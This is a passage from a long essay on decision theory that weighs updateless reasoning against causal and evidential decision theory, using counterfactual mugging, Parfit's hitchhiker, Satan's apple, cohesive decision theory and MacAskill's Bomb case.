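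He also objects to choosing beliefs by the bets they lead to. The Dutch book works only against someone who follows EDT and cares about her other wakings as much as this one. If it were a reason to abandon thirding, a person would have to adjust her estimate of how the coin landed whenever she changed her mind about decision theory or about how much she cared for others. He can think of no other subject where beliefs about the world should depend on values like this.

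DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update doesn't guarantee good bets. Ten people enter a room and God tosses a coin. After heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and after tails they all do. Suppose everyone in red can take a bet that pays $5 after heads and costs $1 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting costs each person 25 cents on average, since she has a 5% chance of winning $5 and a 50% chance of losing $1. Someone who sees her red jacket and still gives heads a 50% chance values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, or $2. She would decline if she counted the losses of all ten people after tails, but she accepts if she doubts that the others will choose as she does or doesn't care what they lose. A thirder in her position would think tails ten times as likely as heads, and would decline.

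Several readers were unconvinced. One compared thirding and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red first and one that adds it second. Each works, but someone who follows both adds the red twice. DiGiovanni replied that the comparison assumes the aim is to match the policy that is best according to the prior, which he disputes. He added that the two recipes do different jobs, since thirding is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do.

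Another reader argued that agents able to modify themselves would often choose to stop updating, so in the long run hardly any agents would still update. The reader thought it would be strange if almost nobody used the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni answered that those agents would not update because their predecessors had bound them not to, and that no predecessor had bound him. *How to not do decision theory backwards* linked to DiGiovanni's post in March 2026.

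## Does paying increase expected utility?

DiGiovanni and his critics disagree about whether an agent should aim for the policy that is best by the prior. Counterfactual mugging is a simple test case because it has only one agent and one payment. Even there, two different calculations are correct. Paying gains $4,950 in expectation under the prior, but loses $100 once the agent knows how the coin landed.

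### Three sums for one payment

| Measure | Cases it includes | Paying compared with refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expected utility | Heads and tails, at 1/2 each | +$4,950 |
| Posterior expected utility | Tails only | −$100 |
| Average over many agents | Everyone who faces the whole set-up, asked or not | +$4,950 each |

Suppose Omega plays once with each of 1,000 people who would pay, tossing a separate coin for each. About 500 coins land tails, and those people pay $50,000 in total. The other 500 people collect $5 million. The group's net gain is about $4.95 million, or $4,950 a person. If Omega plays with 1,000 people who would refuse, they gain and lose nothing. But among the people Omega asks for $100, every refuser ends up $100 better off than every payer.

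These sums are all correct. The −$100 involves no double counting, unlike the $910 that tempted the deciders in the charity problem, which counted one donation nine times. Someone who pays Omega after tails has $100 less, and nothing else changes.

The average over many agents counts money that people actually receive, but it matches the prior only because each person has a separate coin. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the coin is deterministic and the deal happens once. If Omega used a single digit of pi for all 1,000 games, the payers would all lose $100 or all gain $10,000, and their average would never be $4,950. The crowd in Nesov's case is imaginary, so picturing it only restates the 1/2 that the agent would have assigned to heads and adds no further evidence for paying.

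The earlier standpoint is also imaginary, because the agent learns of the game only after the coin toss and so never weighed the two outcomes while both were still possible. Cooper and colleagues allow for this by defining the best prior policy as the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time.

The expected gain of $4,950 from paying also depends on whom else the agent might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival called No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise plays Omega's game. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

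### Which sum should govern the choice

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that Yudkowsky and Soares are vague when they claim that FDT gets agents the most utility. He wrote that they sometimes mean the average over repeated plays of one problem and sometimes an expectation, without specifying when the agent holds it. They also, he added, count what an agent would receive in worlds other than its own.

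Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied to MacAskill that the claim has a definite meaning for UDT, namely that UDT gets the highest expected value by its own prior. MacAskill doubted that this was a sensible standard. He argued that if someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, choosing by her prior would still require her to eat avocado.

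Demski answered that a policy can depend on what she learns. Say she initially thought it 60% likely that she would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 to her if it is the kind she prefers and 0 otherwise. Always eating avocado has a prior expected utility of 0.6, while eating whichever kind she turns out to prefer has a prior expected utility of 1. UDT therefore recommends hummus once she learns that she prefers it. The example resembles the bet on the urn, where updating and updateless agents agree, so it doesn't help decide between the measures in a case like the mugging.

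MacAskill gives a more direct reason for the agent to decide using its posterior probabilities. Under his proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the most utility. An agent that knows the coin landed tails has this certainty, so the principle implies that it should keep its $100. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues similarly about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He agrees that people who take one box mostly leave with $1 million and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. But he still considers taking both rational because it always adds $1,000 to what the agent gets.

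People who calculate expected utility from the prior reply that a good bet can lose. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending FDT, describes a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the coin will land tails but the bettor doesn't know this, it would be silly to criticise her for accepting on the ground that people in her situation always lose. That is right about the bettor, but she staked her money before she knew the result, whereas Omega's agent knows the result and still has the $100. The comparison works only if the agent should treat itself as having already placed a bet, and the two sides disagree about whether it should.

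Demski offers a more general reason to include the heads case. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents predictably get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with that whole process. In the mugging, the process includes a coin that might have landed heads. Demski's principle determines which agents to include in the average, but an agent that has already seen tails can accept that average and still ask why the average should guide its choice.

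### Who gets the benefit

In Newcomb's problem, the person who gives up the $1,000 also gets the million. In Parfit's hitchhiker, too, the person who pays is the one who benefits. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they get there, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

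Once in the city, a causal decision theorist doesn't pay, because she has nothing to gain by it. An evidential decision theorist doesn't pay either, since she already knows she is safe and paying would bring no further good news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

Suppose the driver also mistakes an honest promise for a lie 1% of the time. Then

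EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The policy of paying is better by $979,010. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, points out that the problem may arise even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. With these figures, paying is the better policy at any accuracy above about 50.03%. He also notes that the driver, unlike Omega, has an understandable motive.

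The measures conflict for the hitchhiker in the city as they do for the mugged agent. Paying now costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing more. But of 1,000 hitchhikers who would pay, about 990 reach the city, each having received a rescue worth $1,000,000. Only about 10 of 1,000 refusers get there. Those 10 end up $1,000 better off than the rescued payers, while the other 990 die in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem equivalent to the one with transparent boxes. The driver rescues the agent if she expects to be paid in the city, just as the predictor supplies the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people focus on death in the driver problem and on the abandoned cash in the box problem, or that refusing to pay the driver feels like betraying someone who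 saved your life.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays after tails never receives the $10,000. The same agent would have received it if the coin had landed heads, but the agent knows when it pays that the coin landed tails.

### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Demski names this difference in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an "all-upside" case, choosing from the earlier standpoint is better for the agent in its current situation. In a "mixed-upside" case, it benefits other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy is good depends on the prior.

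His example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out what the predictor predicted. If it treats this prediction as a settled fact, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this will have left the opaque box empty. An agent that takes only the opaque box gets the $1 million itself.

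One reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. On this view, the cases differ because the mugged agent exists whatever it does, while in the other problem a different act can mean that the agent's present situation never comes about. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, if the driver predicts perfectly, someone who would refuse to pay in the city could never be there. But an agent can refuse to pay Omega, since there is no contradiction in the coin landing tails and the agent keeping its $100.

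Demski agreed with the reader and described the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment is a definite improvement, however the chances shift, whereas a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. Let *h* be the prior probability of heads in counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying is then worth

*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100

which is positive only if *h* is above 1/101, or about 1%. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, a homeowner whose policy is to refuse saves the payment if there are no termites and loses nothing if there are. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless termites are certain.

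The two signs of a mixed-upside case, a benefit that goes to another possible self and a verdict that depends on the prior, don't always occur together. In Garrabrant's card game, hiding a low card benefits only the Alice who would have drawn a high one, but hiding it is the better policy for any known mix of high and low cards.

A theory can recommend the updateless choice in all-upside cases without recommending it in mixed ones. Demski gives asymptotic decision theory as an example, and doubts that any natural theory would recommend the updateless choice only in mixed cases. Yudkowsky likewise notes that an agent following his timeless decision theory pays the driver without being updateless. In the city, the agent reasons that if its algorithm had given the answer "refuse", it would have died in the desert.

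Gauthier came to make a similar distinction. Parfit (2001) describes someone who makes himself ignore all threats because an enemy keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless he submits. In a momentary lapse, the enemy then threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat and die. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. *A Trilemma* describes his position as the view that it is rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than never having made it. By that test, the hitchhiker should pay, because she would have died without the commitment. The mugged agent should refuse, because after tails it would have been $100 richer if it had never committed to paying.

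### When Omega asks on both sides of the coin

In a symmetric version of the mugging, an agent that always pays comes out ahead however the coin lands. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks for $100 either way. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent can respond differently to heads and tails, so there are four policies.

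| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

People also call this problem the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, because the agent is in effect playing against the version of itself that would have seen the other side of the coin. The agent saves $100 by refusing, whatever that version would do, but if both would refuse, neither gets the prize.

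An agent that always pays is certain to get $9,900, while an agent that never pays is certain to get nothing. This holds before the toss, after it, and in any group of agents, including one made up only of those who saw tails. An agent that updates and treats its response to the other side of the coin as fixed refuses after both heads and tails, so it is certain to miss $9,900 that it could have had. This is a serious problem for the rule of judging each response separately, only by what it adds in the outcomes that are still possible.

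But an updating agent doesn't have to treat its other response as fixed. It would have reasoned in much the same way if the coin had landed on the other side, so it can take its decision to pay as evidence that it would have paid then too. An evidential decision theorist who believes this pays, because she expects $9,900 from paying and nothing from refusing. She can be certain that the coin landed tails and not care what would have happened after heads, since she would receive the money after tails. Even weak evidence is enough, because paying is worthwhile if it makes her more than one percentage point more confident that she would have paid on the other side. She still refuses in the original mugging, where the only prize is in an outcome she has ruled out.

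A version with unequal prices is meant to weaken this reply. Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, and keeps the prize at $10,000. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. The two requests now differ, so the agent can't simply assume it would respond to both in the same way.

Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent is confident that it would have paid the $100 after heads. It then expects to receive the $10,000 whether or not it pays the $200, so it refuses to pay. But an agent that refuses to pay $200 after tails can't win the prize after heads, so it has no reason to pay the $100 either. An agent that reasons this way on both sides ends up with nothing. Comparing whole policies avoids this problem, because always paying averages $9,850 and no other policy averages more than $4,950.

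The unequal prices make it harder for an updating agent to justify paying, but it still might. The agent might base both responses on a single principle, such as paying whenever the price is small compared with the prize. Paying $200 after tails is then good evidence that it would have paid $100 after heads. To justify the $200 payment, this evidence must raise the agent's confidence that it will receive the prize by more than two percentage points, instead of the one point needed to justify paying $100. An agent that sees no connection between its responses will refuse both requests, which seems a good reason to choose policies rather than individual responses in such problems.

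### Back to the one-sided case

The symmetric version combines the original mugging with its mirror image. In Nesov's original, an agent willing to pay after tails loses $100 if the coin lands tails and gains $10,000 if it lands heads. In the mirror image, the outcomes are swapped. Each mugging alone is a gamble worth $4,950 on average with a fair coin, but together they guarantee $9,900, because the agent receives $10,000 and pays $100 whichever way the coin lands.

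That guarantee is a good reason to accept the pair, but not to accept either gamble alone. A cautious person might take two opposite bets on a football match if together they were certain to make a profit, but turn down each bet by itself. The guarantee also makes always paying better than never paying whatever the odds of the coin, but always paying isn't the best of the four policies at all odds. If the prior probability of heads is below 1/101, the best policy is to pay only after heads, because paying after tails is a bad gamble at those odds, as it is in the original mugging.

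We can turn the symmetric version into the original by reducing one prize. Suppose Omega charges $100 whichever way the coin lands, and offers $10,000 after heads but only Z dollars after tails. If Z is above $100, an agent that always pays makes money however the coin lands. An updateless agent pays in both cases, and so can an updating agent that is confident its two responses will match.

If Z is below $100, an updateless agent no longer pays after heads, because paying would cost more than the tails prize is worth. It still pays after tails, because that secures the $10,000 after heads. An updating agent that sees tails now refuses to pay, because it would lose money even if paying secured the tails prize. With a tails prize of $101, both agents pay after tails and come out $1 ahead. With a prize of $99, only the updateless agent pays, and it loses $100. The symmetric version gives the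 updateless agent no reason to accept that loss unless it already cares about what would have happened after heads.

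## Does the best policy settle what to do once the evidence is in?

An agent that has seen Nesov's coin land tails can accept that paying is the best policy, judged by its prior, and still doubt that this is a reason to hand over $100. The usual reply is that before the toss, the agent would have wanted to commit itself to paying, so it should pay now.

### A commitment that nobody made

Both CDT and EDT accept the first half of this argument, since both advise an agent to commit to paying if it hears of the deal early enough. The problem is the step from the first half to the second. Nesov's agent is in the position of a homeowner who gets a letter from an honest insurer in January. The insurer says that if her house had burned down last year, he would have rebuilt it, because he had correctly predicted that she would pay him $100 afterwards if it didn't burn. The house is still standing,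 so he asks for his $100. She would gladly have bought this insurance, but nobody offered it to her, and she probably won't think she owes him anything.

A real commitment might not help either. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), says that to bind oneself is to turn one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan. Someone who has bound herself to take one box will take one box, but she no longer decides to. If Schwarz is right, an agent that is still deciding isn't bound, so the argument from commitment gives it no reason to follow the plan. The agent could instead have made a resolution that it can still break, but then we need to explain why it should keep the resolution.

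One response is what Schmied (2026) calls the "great commitment". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* invites readers to resolve that from now on they will always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This puts into practice an older argument for FDT, that agents following other theories would modify themselves to follow FDT if they could.

A causal decision theorist can see the appeal of being disposed to pay in Nesov's game. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Omega will someday play it with her, the disposition is worth about half a cent to her today, because Omega has yet to make its prediction and her disposition will influence it.

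By the same reasoning, she has no causal motive to extend the commitment to predictions that somebody has already made, such as one based on her DNA at birth. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. But if an agent never made the great commitment and has just learned that the coin landed tails, the argument gives it no reason to include the current case, since making the commitment now without an exception for that case would only cost it $100.

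It is also hard to say what one has committed to. One reader asked whether he had just promised always to demand $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Schwarz raises a similar worry with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon tries to detect what a person would do in Newcomb's problem, and puts the million in the opaque box only if she would take *both* boxes in that problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and those who would take two get $1,001,000. If the demon is flawless, people disposed to take one box in the original earn more on average only if they are at least slightly more likely to face the original than the Revenge.

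A commenter replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, and UDT can take it into account. A UDT agent that expected to meet the Revenge more often would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So Schwarz's case is a good objection to promising to take one box no matter what, but not to choosing a policy by its prior expected utility.

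### Satan's apple

When an agent does badly only because it can't bind itself, Arntzenius and colleagues blame its lack of self-control rather than its decision theory. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden.

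Meacham gives the first piece a utility of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion has a utility of −10. Eve believes that whether she takes one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many, one more won't get her expelled. Either way, she is better off taking the piece. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all, or almost 1 by stopping after the first hundred.

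Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to do this. They deny that a whole series of choices is subject to any norms of rationality beyond those for each choice. To make the conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve and can't influence the others, so she should say "take it". The others reason in the same way, and Eve has to leave, though no adviser has made a mistake. Eve has the same problem as the advisers, spread over time, and she lacks a way to bind her later selves.

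Meacham states the excuse as a general principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He then shows that this principle would also excuse EDT's result in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Critics object that EDT's followers usually leave with only $1,000, but under the principle this doesn't count against EDT, because before looking they would have bound themselves to take only one box. The principle doesn't excuse CDT if the predictor acted before the agent was born. So CDT's followers still have to explain why they end up poor, and they can no longer reply that EDT's followers do too.

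A baseball example works the same way. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores this and backs the Yankees every time, for an expected gain of $7. An evidential decision theorist would rather win $2 than $1 if told she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told she will lose. She therefore always backs the Red Sox, for an expected loss of $7. Under the principle, her loss is excusable because she would have committed to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke.

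CDT benefits from the excuse in a different case. A man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable prediction says he will visit. Whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. Each city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, which is five hours away, so he wanders for four hours before he picks a city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would go straight to one city or the other.

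Meacham thinks all these results do count against the theories. If Eve could bind herself, she would have more options and so face a different problem. Doing well in that problem wouldn't justify the advice the theories give her in this one. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But this doesn't excuse the theories that advise Eve, because he constructs one that avoids her disaster without binding.

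### Cohesive decision theory

In Meacham's theory, a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem here consists of the agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts open to her. Each strategy CS gets a score,

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences, *iu* for her initial utilities, and the sum runs over the ways the world might be. The agent does whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes. (Eve has no single best strategy, because one more piece is always better, so Meacham lets her settle for one that is close enough.)

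Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the agent as conforming to the plan she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning of her life. This turns the commitment argument into a rule that applies whether or not she ever made the plan and requires no special willpower.

Meacham's formula matches the one for UDT 1.1, with a strategy in place of a policy, but he and Dai conceive of agents differently. Dai's agent is a program, and its choice also determines what its copies and any accurate simulation of it return. Meacham's agent is a person, and he relies on causal or evidential supposition to connect her strategy to the world. His theory is therefore closest to updateless CDT and updateless EDT. Her strategy also responds to her credences, which she has already revised based on what she has learned, whereas Dai's program responds to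 its raw input.

Cohesive decision theory coordinates one person's choices at different times, so it doesn't cover Psy-Kosh's ten people. In a footnote, Meacham sketches an extension that would. It considers assignments of strategies to every possible agent, scores each assignment as a whole, and requires each agent to follow her strategy from the best one.

Several people asked Meacham why it would be reasonable for an agent to act on credences she no longer holds. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean maximising expected utility by one's current credences, they are assuming that the standard theory is correct. If they mean following cohesive decision theory, the agent *is* doing what is reasonable by her current credences, since the strategy takes those credences into account. In his view, giving the intuitively correct advice is what justifies a decision theory.

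Meacham admits that the best policy under his cohesive decision theory sometimes doesn't settle what a person should do. Consider an alcoholic who would most enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but who expects to drink if she goes. Cohesive decision theory compares strategies on the assumption that she will carry them out, so it ranks "go and don't drink" first and recommends going. That would be good advice if she could bind herself not to drink. The assumption is safe for a program that is sure to run its policy, but a person who can't bind herself may follow the advice to go and then drink.

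### Bomb

If intuitive verdicts are the test, the hardest case for any theory of this kind comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A person has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if the prediction was Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying that the prediction was Right and that the bomb was therefore in Left. The person choosing is the last one in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any future dealings.

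Let D be how bad burning to death is for her, in dollars. A policy of taking Right costs $100 every time. A policy of taking Left costs D only when the predictor makes a mistake, which is

D / 10²⁴

on average. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People run much greater risks than one in a trillion trillion to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. Yet the person can see the bomb, and taking Left means burning to death. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to pay the $100, as do CDT and EDT.

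As a commenter noticed, the original wording doesn't say what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the prediction depended only on what the real person would do on seeing an empty box, not on what she would do on seeing a bomb, so an updateless agent that sees a bomb takes Right. To remove the ambiguity, Schmied makes both boxes transparent and has Omega predict what the person would do on seeing the bomb. Taking Right in this version means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. An updateless agent therefore takes Left, as long as it prefers a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to the certainty of spending those hours cleaning.

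Some of the horror may come from not believing the numbers. Suppose the person initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was a fraud who plants a bomb regardless. Since Right costs $100, Left would be the better policy only if burning to death were less bad than losing $100 million. Most people would then take Right even if they followed UDT. MacAskill's stipulations exclude this doubt, but someone looking at a bomb would find it hard to give up.

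Demski points out that the case depends on the predictor's tiny failure rate. If the predictor never erred, someone whose policy was to take Left on seeing a bomb would never see one, and so would never burn. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't help the person looking at the bomb, because the predictor has already made the rare mistake in her case.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

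Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a journal, gives a milder example in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He adds that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdicts from neutral premises.

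Schwarz doesn't deny that a disposition to refuse can be good. An engineer who wanted an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime might well build one that refuses. But a good disposition can lead to an irrational act, and Schwarz thinks it does here.

MacAskill makes room for both judgements by borrowing a distinction from moral philosophy between the standard that makes an act right and the best procedure for choosing acts, which may differ. In chess, for example, a player wins by checkmate but chooses moves better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. He proposes that we judge acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its causal expected utility. It can then be right to be the kind of person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, and also right to defect in the one at hand. He therefore finds it odd to treat FDT as a rival to CDT, since FDT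 seems to describe a good procedure, while CDT is a standard for which acts are right.

Distinguishing acts from dispositions works well for someone deciding what sort of person to become. It doesn't recover everything that UDT recommends, because updating also changes how dispositions are evaluated. In Schmied's example, a counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, an agent who knows that the coin landed tails would lose $100 and gain nothing from a disposition to pay in this one-off game. Judging dispositions instead of acts therefore favors paying only if the agent does it early enough. MacAskill could accept that, since he sees no reason to pay. But anyone who thinks that the agent should pay needs more than the distinction between acts and dispositions.

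An engineer could also keep the decision theory and change what the agent wants. Schwarz imagines a man so proud that he would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than submit. This man refuses to pay under ordinary CDT, and blackmailers who know him stay away. Someone who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will likewise cooperate with her twin. Schwarz grants that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never comes up.

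Schmied hopes to end the quarrel by changing its subject. On this proposal, decision theory says which acts are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" says which acts we should bind ourselves to even though they will be irrational when the time comes. UDT and FDT belong to the second. Causal decision theorists could then agree to pay Omega and take Left without calling either act rational. (Schmied offers this as an easier way to persuade people, and personally thinks that the LessWrong view is closer to the truth.)

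To show that a real person might take Left, Schmied describes a committed agent in front of the bomb. She weeps and reaches for Right, but can't take it, because she would betray her past self and hate herself for it. If she literally can't take Right, she is Schwarz's automaton. If she could, but would hate herself more than she fears burning, her utilities have changed, and CDT now recommends Left as well. In either case, the example doesn't give someone without this loyalty a reason to take Left.

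Dai objected in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too early. He wanted an account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational. Until someone ruled that out, he saw no reason to concede that we should make our future selves irrational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai was willing to consider this if it made the concept clearer, but not just to win people over, since that could leave everyone more confused in the long run.

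Dai's reply states a goal but doesn't show that anyone can reach it. The two-facet view has a different problem, because in Bomb one facet supports Left and the other supports Right. The person still has to take a box, so she needs to know which facet to follow.

### Putting a whole procedure into a problem

Demski argues that we can't separate the two evaluations in this way, because a decision problem is more than a moment of choice. He calls a combination of beliefs, utilities and available actions a "decision-point". Critics of UDT usually describe a decision-point, such as standing in front of a bomb, and ask what to do there. A "decision procedure" takes in any decision-point and returns an action. For Demski, a proper decision problem takes in a whole decision procedure and returns a world, perhaps with some randomness. The problem may call the procedure several times along the way,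 including when a predictor imagines a choice. We can then run different procedures through the same problem and compare the results.

This exposes a flaw in some familiar examples. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. An agent that follows CDT smokes. But if everyone in the population follows CDT, everyone smokes, with or without the gene, so smoking no longer indicates who has it. An agent that knows it follows CDT must either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to it. Demski concludes that CDT doesn't fit the problem as described, and that we can't fairly blame a procedure for its choices after giving it false beliefs.

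He therefore wants the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, meaning that they match the true probabilities in the problem. He considers two definitions, and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows how they differ. In his version, Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and fills it only if the agent would leave the small box behind. (Demski says that the agent should leave the small box even if the large one is empty. Under this rule, what it does about an empty box makes no difference to Omega, so it should take the small one.)

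If an agent would take both boxes, Omega imagines it in front of a full large box, predicts that it would take both, and leaves the large box empty. In the imagined scene, the agent is certain that the large box is full. Should that certainty count as accurate?

Under *observation-calibration*, it can. Each call to the procedure supplies an observation, and the agent's beliefs must equal the true probabilities given that observation. Whenever someone really observes a full box, the box is full, so the agent should be certain that it is full, even if Omega only imagined the observation.

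*Subjective-state-calibration* concerns how often a state of mind is right across all its occurrences in the problem, real or imagined. Once in every run, this agent is certain that the box is full, and each time the box is empty. To repair the problem, Omega has to imagine an agent that sees what *appears* to be a full box and knows that it might be imaginary. If the agent expects to leave the small box, every run contains one imagined sighting and one real one. A causal decision theorist who thinks the two equally likely then leaves the small box, for the same reason that she takes one box in Newcomb's original problem if she might be a simulation.

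So the second definition gives updating agents enough doubt to choose well, while the first lets Omega consult an agent that has no doubt. Nesov's mugging and Bomb are legitimate problems only under the first. Demski leans towards the first because it seems more general, though he says he could come to think the two equally general. One can recast essentially any problem of the second kind as one of the first, but the reverse seems to require limits on what a predictor may imagine. If we accept the first definition and judge procedures by their average results, leaving the small box and paying Omega are both correct. UDT is then optimal for each such problem, provided someone gives it the right prior.

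The argument depends largely on the second "if". Generality helps us decide which problems we may pose, but it isn't a reason to grade the answers by an average over all runs. Someone who wants advice at a single decision-point can agree that Bomb is a well-formed problem in which taking Left does best on average, and still ask what she should do about the bomb in front of her. David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, even if a fully rational agent could never be in their situation. Demski replies that nobody designing an agent would put flaws in on purpose. That is a good reply for a designer, but it doesn't apply to the person facing the bomb, who isn't designing an agent.

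### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's other argument is meant for people who don't think like designers. He says that when we call something an agent, we are picking out many parts and choices that serve common purposes, as a heart pumps blood for the rest of the body. Good advice to an agent shouldn't set its own decisions against each other. One way to make this precise is to reject a procedure if some alternative would be better when judged from at least one decision point in the problem and worse when judged from none.

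Eve fails this test. At every piece, she would rather stop after a hundred than take them all, yet she takes them all and loses Eden. An agent that refuses to pay in the symmetric mugging, whether the coin lands heads or tails, fails too. After either result, it would prefer the policy of always paying, which gets it $9,900 instead of nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues can still insist that each choice was rational on its own. But if the person choosing expects to be around for all the choices, it seems strange for her to be content with advice she would want to change at every step.

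In Nesov's original mugging, however, the agent's only decision comes after tails. By then it prefers to keep its $100, and it has no other decision that refusing could frustrate. Taken literally, the test even permits Psy-Kosh's deciders to say "yea", because each of them values a policy of "yea" at $910 and "nay" at $700, and the bystanders who would object have no decision to make.

Demski sketches a view, which he says he hasn't fully worked out, in which an agent can be uncertain about what it ultimately cares about and can act on different answers at different decision-points. An agent that wants utility only in the real world can treat the result of Omega's coin toss as part of that uncertainty, and may then refuse to pay without being inconsistent. An agent whose values don't depend on how the coin landed should pay.

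So someone who cares only about what her present choice will bring her can still keep her $100 in the original mugging. The argument from conflict gives her no reason to pay there, but it does give her one when Omega asks whichever way the coin lands, because she could then actually receive the prize she would miss by refusing.

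## Why care about outcomes in roles one does not occupy?

Someone who keeps her $100 after tails may still accept UDT. Perhaps she doesn't value the money that Omega would have paid after heads. In that case she should also refuse under UDT, since it takes an agent's utilities as given.

A reader of *SUDT* made this point about Fallenstein's version of the mugging. There the coin had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, it has landed heads, and choosing H will save the world while choosing T will destroy it. Fallenstein's model has two outcomes, good and bad. The reader used four, by asking of each whether it happens in the decider's own world or in a world she isn't in. Suppose a good outcome in her own world is worth 1 to her, a bad one is worth −1, and anything that happens in another world is worth 0. Then

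EU(H) = 1/1,000 × 1 + 999/1,000 × 0 = 0.001

EU(T) = 1/1,000 × (−1) + 999/1,000 × 0 = −0.001

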